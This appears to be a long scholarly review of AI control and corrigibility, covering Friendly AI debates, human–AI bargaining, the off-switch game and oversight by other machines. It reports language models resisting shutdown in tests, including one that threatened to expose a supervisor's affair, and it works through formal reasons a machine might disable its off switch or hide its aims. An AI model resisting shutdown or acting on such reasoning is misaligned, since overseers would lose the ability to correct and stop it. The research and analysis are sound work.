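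This kind of influence lasts only as long as the AI respects its programmers' judgement. If the AI thought they would make the claim 10% of the time when the claim was false, its confidence would rise only to 50%. A superintelligence would probably find many mistakes in what its programmers had told it, so it would trust their word less and less. Yudkowsky was partly content with this, since his ideal AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was.

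He objected only to safeguards that the AI would want to remove. Radiation, for example, can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and a friendly AI would not want such an accident to make it unfriendly. He expected it to help build protections against this, much as a driver who plans to drink may give a friend his car keys while still sober.

A shared goal differs from the built-in rule that Tymes counted as a leash because it shapes what the AI wants, whereas a leash limits how the AI can act on what it wants. His argument that leashes break does not apply to an AI that wants what its makers want, but it applies in full if its makers are wrong about what it wants.

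### Getting the goals right in time

The main objection is that the makers have to get the goals right before the AI becomes too strong to correct. Yudkowsky listed this condition among his own assumptions as "Get it right the first time", meaning that the makers must not make any error that they and the AI cannot undo later. He thought programmers were almost certain to make errors, so he looked for a design that could recover from them.

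He divided the work into the *content* of friendliness (the decisions the AI should make), its *acquisition* (the AI's ability to learn what friendliness is), and its *structure* (what makes the AI want to learn this). The programmers might, for example, wrongly teach the AI that people don't mind being deceived for their own good. If the AI can and wants to learn about friendliness, it will discover the mistake by asking people or watching how they react. But if it doesn't care whether it has misunderstood friendliness, it can learn that people hate being deceived and still deceive them.

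The design therefore reduces how much the makers have to get right at the start. They can be wrong about many moral questions as long as they are right about what makes the AI want to correct its answers. But they have to get that part right before seeing how it works in a superintelligence. They also cannot rely on asking the AI, because Yudkowsky himself assumes it could hide its real aims.

Makers who are unsure whether they gave an AI the right goals could also keep a leash as a backup. If there were a 10% chance that the goals were wrong and an independent 10% chance that the leash would fail, the chance of both would be 1%. But the two might not be independent, because an AI with wrong goals would look for ways to break the leash. Yudkowsky opposed thinking in terms of control at all. His argument shows that a leash is not enough, but it doesn't show that having one does harm.

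Another difficulty is that his plan requires designers who can decide which goal comes first and how the others depend on it. Today's language models are not built this way. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that engineers write the procedure that trains a model, but not the concepts and rules that the model ends up with. They can train it to behave as if it shared human goals, but they cannot yet inspect it to confirm that friendliness is the one thing it values for its own sake.

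### Why people might bargain with an AI

In May 2000, Tymes advised making it in the AIs' own interest not to kill people. Unlike Friendly AI, this does not require giving the AI good goals, because two parties can trade without liking each other. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on it, since the AI in his worst case would be so powerful that it would not need to cooperate. People who favour bargains therefore have to explain what the AI would gain by making one.

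Sekatskaya illustrates the drawbacks of coercion by asking readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. She says she would feel anger, fear, disappointment and above all mistrust. In her view, such a threat gives AI systems a reason to hide their real aims, and it works only while humans know more and can do more than the AI. She doubts that humans can keep this advantage, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which humans and AIs cooperate because both benefit.

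Yudkowsky's warning about human instincts applies to her thought experiment, because an AI may feel nothing like anger. But her argument does not depend on the AI feeling anger. Bostrom's paperclip maker would hide its aims from people who might retrain it simply because retraining would mean fewer paperclips.

On this view, superintelligence is more of a political problem than a technical one. People and AIs would have to find a way to live together while each could hurt the other, as rival states do, and an attempt to control the AIs could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. This assumes that both sides are vulnerable. Rival states negotiate because a war would badly hurt both, but an AI that people could not hurt would have no such reason to negotiate.

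### The game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to ask when peace would be in the interest of both humans and AIs. They consider AIs that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and are "moderately powerful", meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot in an open fight.

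Humans and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein give these outcomes the following values.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
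| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are only illustrative, but their order matters. A successful attacker takes the resources the other side would have used, although the fighting destroys some of them. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is the better choice for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

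The table also shows why giving up control is not enough. If people leave the AI alone, it still gains 2,000 by attacking them, because it wants the resources they use. Sekatskaya may be right that coercion gives an AI a reason to deceive people, but conflicting goals would give it one even without coercion.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help either. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, an AI with unwanted goals should expect the company that owns it to delete or reprogram it. For example, a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have a replacement that shares 80%. Courts and police would side with the owner, so the AI has little to lose by breaking the law.

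### Which rights would make peace pay

One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so both would do better if the AI worked for humans.

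This peace would be fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the 3,999 would satisfy both sides. Humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make obedience as good as fighting, which would leave them with at most 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but if they did, it would attack.

The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans give something up with every improvement in its treatment, so they would be tempted to take the right away later. If the AI expected this, it would do better to attack first.

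Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to go to war would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals.

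They describe each trade with smaller numbers. If nobody trades, each side gets 1, and if both keep their word, each gets 3. Without a court, a party that takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the other gets 0, so neither risks trading. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so keeping the bargain is better.

A gain of 3 is small next to 5,000, but trade can be repeated, while a successful attack ends it. On these figures, attacking a peaceful partner brings 2,000 more than leaving it alone, so 667 trades would make up the difference. If humans and AIs made billions of contracts, as Salib and Goldstein imagine, peace would soon be worth far more than war. An earlier version of the article, which Goldstein (2024) posted in August, compares this to how economic ties promote peace between countries.

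Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by holding back, however much it could have earned from trade. Each side has to believe the other wants peace, and secretive AIs and frightened governments could easily doubt it.

If AIs are becoming more powerful, an AI that wants to attack does better to wait, while humans do better to strike early. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They think trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. But an AI could trade peacefully until it no longer needed people, then attack with what it had earned. If both sides could foresee that moment, humans would have a reason to attack before then.

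### What people could offer

Molloy had asked why an AI would want to be friendly, and Leitl replied in September 2000 that agents learn to cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, can recognise those they have dealt with before, and both gain from the dealings. A shopkeeper gives honest change to a regular customer because he expects her to return, she would remember being cheated, and both gain from the sale.

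He thought that people and a superintelligence could meet the first two conditions but not the third, because it would gain as little from us as we gain from an ant colony under a tree three streets away. In another message, which list member Samantha Atkins quoted in her reply, he wrote that "You can't reciprocate to a god in any meaningful way." Atkins considered answering that we are conscious beings and that we created it. But she imagined a voice telling her to "Go tell it to the chimps", and was left hoping that great intelligence would lead to compassion. Two days later she gave a more practical answer, that people would know things about running societies in the real world that the AIs would take time to learn.

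Salib and Goldstein answer Leitl with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 designs or sort 100 crates, while a person can produce one design or sort ten crates. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up ten designs for every crate it sorts. If a person sorts ten crates, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can produce 100 designs. It could give the person two designs for the hour's work, and both would gain. A more intelligent AI may still gain from hiring people because its time has become so valuable.

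The argument shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them. If the land and energy that support one person could instead run a machine that sorts 20 crates an hour, the AI would get more by taking those resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that a very powerful AI might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them, and they do not expect their proposal to restrain such a system.

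### An AI that lives off human work

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI too strong to punish might spare people. The AI he considers doesn't care about human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He asks what would restrain it as people's position weakens.

| What people can do | What the AI does, if it is patient enough |
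|---|---|
| Punish theft at a cost they are willing to pay | Buys the zinc, even if it is not patient |
| Move some of their production to a rival AI | Takes a little, so that they stay |
| Neither punish the AI nor leave | Taxes them, so that they keep producing |
| Refuse to produce more than they need, when the AI has only one chance to take it | Pays in advance |

The case in which people can neither punish the AI nor leave is closest to what pessimists expect. Suppose the AI could seize all the zinc and get 100 this year, but people would then produce so little that it would get only 10 a year afterwards. If it taxed them instead, it would get 40 every year. It would tax them if next year's zinc were worth at least two-thirds as much to it as this year's. Beekeepers reason similarly when they leave a hive enough honey to survive the winter.

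These numbers are invented, but Thompson's general condition works the same way. He expects a superintelligence to meet it because software can last indefinitely and so has a long future to consider. But its speed could make it less patient. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than people, a year's wait for zinc would feel like a million years. If it valued the future by its own experience of time, it might not want to wait. An AI that expected a rival to take the zinc first would also be in a hurry.

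The model depends even more on the assumption that production falls after the theft. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with machines that yielded 50 a year, it would get 100 now and 50 every year after, which is better than 40 every year. Stealing would then pay more however patient the AI was. Thompson answers with comparative advantage, but an AI that can build cheap mining machines need not spend its own valuable time on mining.

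Thompson's last case assumes that people can credibly refuse to work and that the AI would rather leave them alone than take what little they have. The AI pays in advance only if the zinc will still be worth enough to it on delivery. If trading is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, the delay must not reduce the value of the trade by more than 40%. A strike would be hard to organise among billions of people, and it would fail if the AI wanted the land they live on.

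Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But if the AI needs nothing from people, it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

Even when the model works, its outcomes are often grim. The AI that taxes people gives them nothing in return. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, and give them food, healthcare and education only as far as these made them more productive. That is better than extinction, but it is still domination, which Sparrow objected to even from a kind AI.

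### Joining the machines

If people merged with AI, they would become superintelligent themselves and would not need to offer a superintelligence anything. LaTorra wanted to restrain AI until humans could merge with it, and Turney called such a merger "fusion". Some members of the Extropians list imagined cyborgs, people with computers connected to their brains, while others preferred *uploads*, human minds copied onto computers.

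Molloy suggested that cyborgs could watch for runaway AIs. In a passage Atkins quoted, Leitl objected that the biological part of a cyborg would be too slow and that useful implants would take too long to develop. Leitl added that by then a self-improving AI might already have broken out of the network and killed everyone to be safe. Atkins replied that an augmented person could direct several AI agents working at full speed and only judge their results. She did not expect AI with full human abilities to arrive much sooner than augmented people.

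How much the human part would slow a cyborg down depends on how much of the work it has to do. Suppose a person spends 1% of her working time on judgements she cannot delegate. Even if machines do the rest instantly, she can work at most 100 times faster than before, while an AI that needs no human judgement might work a million times faster. Atkins's cyborg would be useful until such an AI existed, which is mostly what Atkins claimed. After that, the cyborg would be like Aguirre's chief executive, with a staff too fast to supervise.

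Uploads would not have this problem because they would have no biological part. On 28 September 2000, Leitl proposed that nobody should build AIs by artificial evolution until uploading was a mature technology. People would slow the transition down, bring across as many others as they could, and then "release the brakes". He hoped some uploads would look after those who stayed behind, such as the Amish, who he thought would otherwise die out. He expected that giving up the technology altogether would not work for long, and stressed that his own plan only *might* work.

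His plan would still leave some people with the problem of control. Those who refused to upload, or could not afford to, would live among far more capable minds whose goodwill they could not enforce. Those minds would start with human aims, but Yudkowsky argued that a Sysop was needed because humans who became Powers would bring dangerous human instincts with them. Most people would be less dangerous than Bostrom's paperclip maker, but history gives little reason to trust every human with that much power.

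Merger also needs a temporary leash, because somebody has to hold AI back until uploading is ready. Governments would have to control the people who want to build a superintelligence, rather than the superintelligence itself. That may be easier, since those people are no more intelligent than the governments' own advisers, but it would have to work in every country that could build one.

### Yudkowsky's case against delay

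In April 2001, Leitl asked other list members whether they let their children play Russian roulette, and told them to "just hold the horses until we're ready." Yudkowsky replied that every choice carried some risk, and people who could not tolerate any might end up with more. They might reject a guaranteed 20% risk in favor of a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk.

The average risk of the gamble is 0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%, almost three times the 20% they turned down. Yudkowsky thought Bill Joy, who had called for people to give up the most dangerous technologies, was making this mistake. Yudkowsky argued that an attempt to stop AI would almost certainly fail and might leave "rogue factions" to build it in secret.

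The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky assumed all the inputs without giving evidence. If the attempt to stop AI had more than a two-thirds chance of removing the risk, it would be the better choice even if failure raised the risk to 60%. If failure raised the risk only to 25%, the attempt would need more than a 20% chance of success. If failure left the risk at 20%, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile, ignoring the benefits lost by doing without AI in the meantime.

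Leitl also wanted a delay, which can reduce the risk without removing it, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't describe that option. Suppose a delay has an even chance of lowering the risk to 10%, because people use the time well, or raising it to 25%, because secret projects get ahead. The average is 17.5%, slightly lower than the 20% risk of going ahead. These numbers are invented, as Yudkowsky's are, and small changes to them would make going ahead the safer choice.

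Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if someone explained why slowing down reduces risk in at least as much detail as he had explained why it increases risk. He thought people should develop Friendly AI before nanotechnology, rather than everything as fast as possible, because success with Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the other way round. Leitl wanted uploads before AI for a similar reason. Each of them needed everyone else to follow his preferred order, and neither had a way to enforce it.

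## Whether a more intelligent agent would accept correction

In the delegation model, the agent cannot remove its limits, so it does not matter whether it wants to. A superintelligence might find a way to remove them, and then what it wants would matter a great deal. People could still control it if it was willing to let them correct it or switch it off, but they would have much less hope of control if it used its intelligence to stop them.

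### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

According to Omohundro (2008), a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. It chooses whatever it expects to win the most games, and it cannot win any while turned off, so it would resist even without a fear of death. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if an engineer keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal of winning at chess counts against doing so.

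The same reasoning applies to an agent that makes paperclips, cures diseases or fetches coffee, since it needs power to do any of these things. A weak robot might give in because it expects to lose the struggle. A more intelligent one would have a better chance of winning, so it would have more reason to resist.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have more than one goal. A household robot that wants to cook dinner and to respect its owner's wishes has a reason to stay on, but also a reason to switch off if she tells it to. What it does depends on how much weight each goal has. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent about to cause one may have good reason to let people stop it.

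He is right that the chess argument establishes a motive but not an outcome. But his reply works only if someone first builds agents that give enough weight to what people want.

### Paying a machine to switch off

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility*. As Thorstad reports their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

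Rewarding an agent for shutting down does not reliably make it accept correction. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 more games. If its designers offer a bonus worth 90 wins for shutting down, it will still protect itself from the switch. If they offer 110, it will press the switch itself, or misbehave until they do. At exactly 100, it has no reason to interfere, but none to repair a broken switch either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Soares and his colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

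Thornley (2024) proved a more general result in *The shutdown problem*. An agent that meets several innocent-looking conditions will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after one. It will often do so even when it has to give up something else it values.

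One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad doubts that this would hold once a person has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes may likewise prefer to keep working only until someone objects. It can also learn from the objection, because people rarely try to switch an agent off without a reason.

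### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model on the idea that a person's decision to press the off switch carries information. The machine's objective is to do what is best for a particular human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. For a given action, it can act at once by bypassing the human or disabling its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the machine off.

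If the human never makes mistakes, the machine cannot do better than to wait for her decision. She will approve the action if it is good for her and stop it if it is bad, which is also the machine's objective. This holds even if the machine calculates that the action is almost certainly good, since waiting does no harm and might prevent an error.

A simple example shows how much difference people's mistakes make. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability *e*. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average.

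If the machine waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*). It loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Its average gain from waiting is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is above one half, waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below 1 − *p*.

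| Machine's confidence *p* that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Human error at which the machine stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

The limit means that the machine waits only if the human makes fewer mistakes than it would alone, since a machine that acts at once will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is below one half, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and it waits only if *e* is below *p*. The better the machine knows what we want, the less reason it has to obey us. In altamira's mutiny example, the machine refuses an order because it foresees harm better than its owner does. Here the same advantage gives it a reason to disable its switch.

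The machine tolerates more human error when a bad action would do more harm. If it is 99.9% sure of an action, it would normally accept a human error rate of only 0.1%. If a bad action would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, it would accept about 9%, because even a poor judge is worth consulting when a mistake would be so harmful.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, showed that a machine whose beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* waits only if *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. Here *β* measures how erratic the human is. If *β* is 5, she approves an action worth 10 about 88% of the time. A machine with a standard deviation of 10 then waits if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and 10. If it learns enough to halve its standard deviation, the range shrinks to between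 −2.5 and 2.5.

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They also consider making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants, which gives it more reason to defer. Beyond a certain point, however, this makes the machine less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

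### When obedience costs the human

Three of the four people who devised the off-switch game went on to study a machine that learns from many orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what its owner wants and then does that. Suppose a woman orders dinner through a robot every evening and nearly always avoids fish. One night she picks the fish stew by mistake. The obedient robot serves it, while the other robot may bring her usual lentils.

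They proved that a robot that makes the best use of its evidence does at least as well on average as a blindly obedient one, and that the two do equally well only if the owner never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions, the learning robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only orders that were right. An owner who made more mistakes gained more from this in the end, but had to wait longer because the robot learned less from each of her orders.

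This result assumes that the robot's model of its owner's preferences includes everything she cares about. Suppose the robot considers taste and price but not allergies. If she refuses a cheap, tasty dish because she is allergic to it, the robot will attribute her refusal to carelessness and serve the dish anyway. In the simulations, a robot that left out things that mattered disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot that considered everything relevant and some irrelevant things too erred towards obedience, and still learned what its owner wanted.

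Milli and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a robot obeys its first ten orders, even if it disagrees with them, and checks whether its model of the owner can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this safeguard did better than robots without it when their model of the owner was incomplete, and just as well when it was complete. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

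The safeguard can catch only gaps that show up early. An owner may give thousands of orders before one depends on how she would weigh a stranger's life against her own comfort. A more capable machine can create more situations where such a question arises for the first time.

### Fully updated deference

Critics of the off-switch game object that the machine's deference is temporary, because the human is useful to it only as a source of information. Once it has learned all it can from her, it has no reason to defer to her. Arbital has a page on this objection, titled "Problem of fully updated deference".

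Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with sources of information other than the human may disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the machine's need to learn from the human among the conditions on which the result depends, along with proper uncertainty about its goal and reasonably rational human interventions.

In the worked example, suppose that *p* is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time. Waiting for her answer is worth 5. The machine could instead read her old e-mails and reach a verdict that is wrong only 5% of the time. Following that verdict is worth more, 10*p* − 10 × 0.05, or 5.5. Once the machine has read the e-mails, it has no further use for her answer. If it concludes from them that the action is good, its confidence rises to about 97%, and it would then wait for her only if she erred less than about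 3% of the time.

If the machine has learned what she wants, she gains from its disobedience, as she did when it brought her the lentils. Even then, she may know something it doesn't and so foresee a disaster it does not expect.

The greater danger is that the machine is confident and wrong. A machine with no information about allergies can become as confident as one with complete information about its owner. It then stops deferring to her when she most needs it to defer. A superintelligence would probably learn faster than any other machine, so this kind of deference would end sooner, whether or not it had learned the right thing.

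### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human reasons perfectly and both want the same thing.

In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is equally likely to be the old kind or the new kind, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values.

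| Her operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks her first, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses with version 1.0, where agreeing would lose 1 on average, and agrees with version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

The AI can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, and she now knows from a question that the code is new, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. This is the best plan for both of them, and under it the AI bypasses her half the time.

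Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the AI asks about both kinds of code if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it asks only about the riskier kind. The extra detail makes her a better judge of the riskier code, and she can use that detail best if the AI asks her about that code alone.

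The AI could also defer every time if it could tell her everything it had observed. That is easy when the observation is "old code", but a superintelligence could hardly tell a person everything it knew about an economy. Garber and colleagues found that when the AI can share only part of what it has observed, letting it send more messages can make it defer less often.

In these examples, the AI avoids shutdown for the human's benefit, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that such payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. For example, the woman may want to be asked before anyone deletes her files.

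### Machines that avoid learning or mishear the answer

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the original result also depends on strong assumptions about how the machine reasons. Waiting is attractive because it brings information, but some agents have reason to avoid it. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. An agent may also avoid information because it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly. An advanced AI would probably have some doubt of this kind, since exact updating is often too demanding for any real computer.

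Neth's argument removes the guarantee but does not show that machines would often avoid learning. How much this matters depends on how large the machine's doubts are and how much is at stake.

He also considers a machine that may mishear the human, and uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and asking is worth only 40.5, compared with 40 for booking at once.

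A little noise can cancel such a small advantage. If Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, he should stop asking. With the first range, he should keep asking until he misreads about 31% of the answers. A confident machine should therefore ask the people it serves only if it very rarely misreads their answers.

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents in a group can stop waiting for approval even when each would wait if it were acting alone. Suppose one agent wants to order stock for a shop and another wants to advertise. Each expects its own action to be worth 6, with a standard deviation of 10. With the same erratic human as before, each waits because 6 is below the limit of 10. But if stock and advertising together are worth 6 more than the sum of the two alone, each agent expects to add 12 by acting when the other acts, so neither would wait if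 it expected the other to go ahead.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise if the two actions' combined value equals the sum of their separate values. But people often use several agents because their work is worth more in combination.

### Designs that do not rely on uncertainty

The off-switch game also assumes that the machine wants what is good for the human. A machine without this goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, could be unsure what people want and still have no reason to ask them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls making a machine want what is good for people a difficult open problem, and offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of goals meant to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such guarantees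 apply only to an agent that has the specified goals, which is as hard to confirm here as it is with Friendly AI.

Thornley proposes building agents with no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Such an agent compares ways of spending the next two hours, or the next five, but never prefers five hours to two, so it has no reason to resist being shut down after two. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way in 2026. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could step on a button to make the game last longer. They learned to collect coins efficiently whatever the game's length, and to choose between lengths almost at random.

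Thorstad thinks this method sacrifices too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent plays the short game half the time and averages 50.5 coins. However, part of this loss is intended, since an agent that will do anything for a longer game has the same problem as the chess robot. The method would be more attractive if designers could make an agent that was indifferent to shutdown by its overseers but still took care not to break down by accident.

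An agent that cares about its overseer may still switch her off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) trained a simulated "child" agent under a "mother" that could interrupt its rewards, and gave the child a way to switch her off. In the training world, the child switched her off when the reward for care was below about 82% of its own reward. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow with whatever else the agent could gain. That would be hard to arrange for a superintelligence because it could gain so much.

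Developers may also be able to make a system corrigible by training for it directly. *The Veto Variable* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a system that stays corrigible. Experiments could partly answer how well this works.

### Tests with language models

In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test so far. They gave 13 language models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems after that. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

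The models were instructed to finish the problems and had no instruction to allow the shutdown, so their behaviour may only show that they were trying to finish the task. When the experimenters told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

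Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that clearer instructions could eliminate the resistance in three leading models. It disappeared when they explained how to comply, and also when they told the model it was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. That reason would be unlikely to reassure an agent determined to survive, so confusion about the instructions more likely explains much of the resistance.

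In another experiment, which is harder to explain as confusion, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional e-mails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence is far too weak to show that future systems would do so when resisting would cause a catastrophe. None of the models Schlatter tested could have caused serious harm by continuing to run, and most of the 13 showed little resistance. The tests do show that whether a model complies can depend on how carefully the instruction is worded. In an emergency, people may not have time to work out which wording a system will follow.

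### Why the human should keep the veto

So far the off-switch game has shown what the machine should do, given what it knows. The human knows less about the machine than the machine knows about itself, which changes what is rational for her to do.

Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that the machine's aims are good. If they are, 95% of its proposals would benefit her, and if they are bad, only 10% would. Overall, 78% of its proposals would benefit her. With gains and losses of 10 as before, letting the machine act freely is worth 20 × 0.78 − 10, or 5.6. If she misjudges 15% of proposals, keeping a veto is worth 7.8 − 1.5, or 6.3. She should keep the veto, even though she makes mistakes three times as often as a machine with good aims.

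A machine with good aims would reach the opposite conclusion. It knows that its proposals are right 95% of the time, and by its figures the veto reduces the value of its work from 9 to 8, so it has a reason to disable the switch. The two can disagree without either reasoning badly, because only the machine can see its aims. She therefore needs a machine that accepts her veto even when it estimates that doing so would make things worse, and a machine's uncertainty about her wishes will not always lead it to accept.

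Her case is stronger if a machine with bad aims could do much greater harm. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that its aims are bad, but each harmful proposal from such a machine would make her lose 1,000. Without a veto, she can expect to lose about 0.1. With the veto and the same 15% error rate, she can expect to gain about 6.6.

These figures apply if she judges a hostile machine's proposals as accurately as a friendly one's, but a hostile machine would try to mislead her. If she thinks the machine's aims are 80% likely to be good and all gains and losses are 10, the veto is still worth keeping as long as she stops at least 46% of the harmful proposals a hostile machine would make.

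## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

The human in the last example needs oversight to use her veto well. Oversight means checking an agent's work well enough to catch what should be stopped. Since the machine is more intelligent than she is, she can oversee it only if checking the work takes less skill than doing it, or if she has help, perhaps from other machines.

### Setting machines to watch machines

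In a 1991 article for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, Turney wrote that people might control a superintelligent machine by threatening to destroy it, but that somebody would have to watch it constantly. He argued that the machine could outsmart a human supervisor or a simple program, so it seemed that the supervisor would have to be another superintelligent machine. He compared this to trusting wolves to keep each other from attacking sheep.

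Molloy was more hopeful. In September 2000, Leitl asked him how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would ever be hostile. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Molloy (2000) suggested using a few million of the AIs as police, psychologists and executioners for the rest. Only supervisors that performed above average would reproduce, and the best would govern an "AI meritocracy".

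But somebody has to measure how well the supervisors perform. If Molloy counted arrests, he would breed supervisors that arrest harmless AIs, and if he counted days without trouble, he would breed supervisors that report nothing. To reward them for catching real offenders, he would already have to know which AIs were offenders, and he needed the supervisors to find that out.

Leitl (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, objected to the police force itself. He called it "a serious mistake" to let anything powerful but short of superhuman monitor a whole population under central control, and compared tolerating this to playing Russian roulette every afternoon. He also thought it extremely unlikely that a billion AIs would all begin to improve themselves explosively in the same minute. The first to do so could therefore become far more capable than its police.

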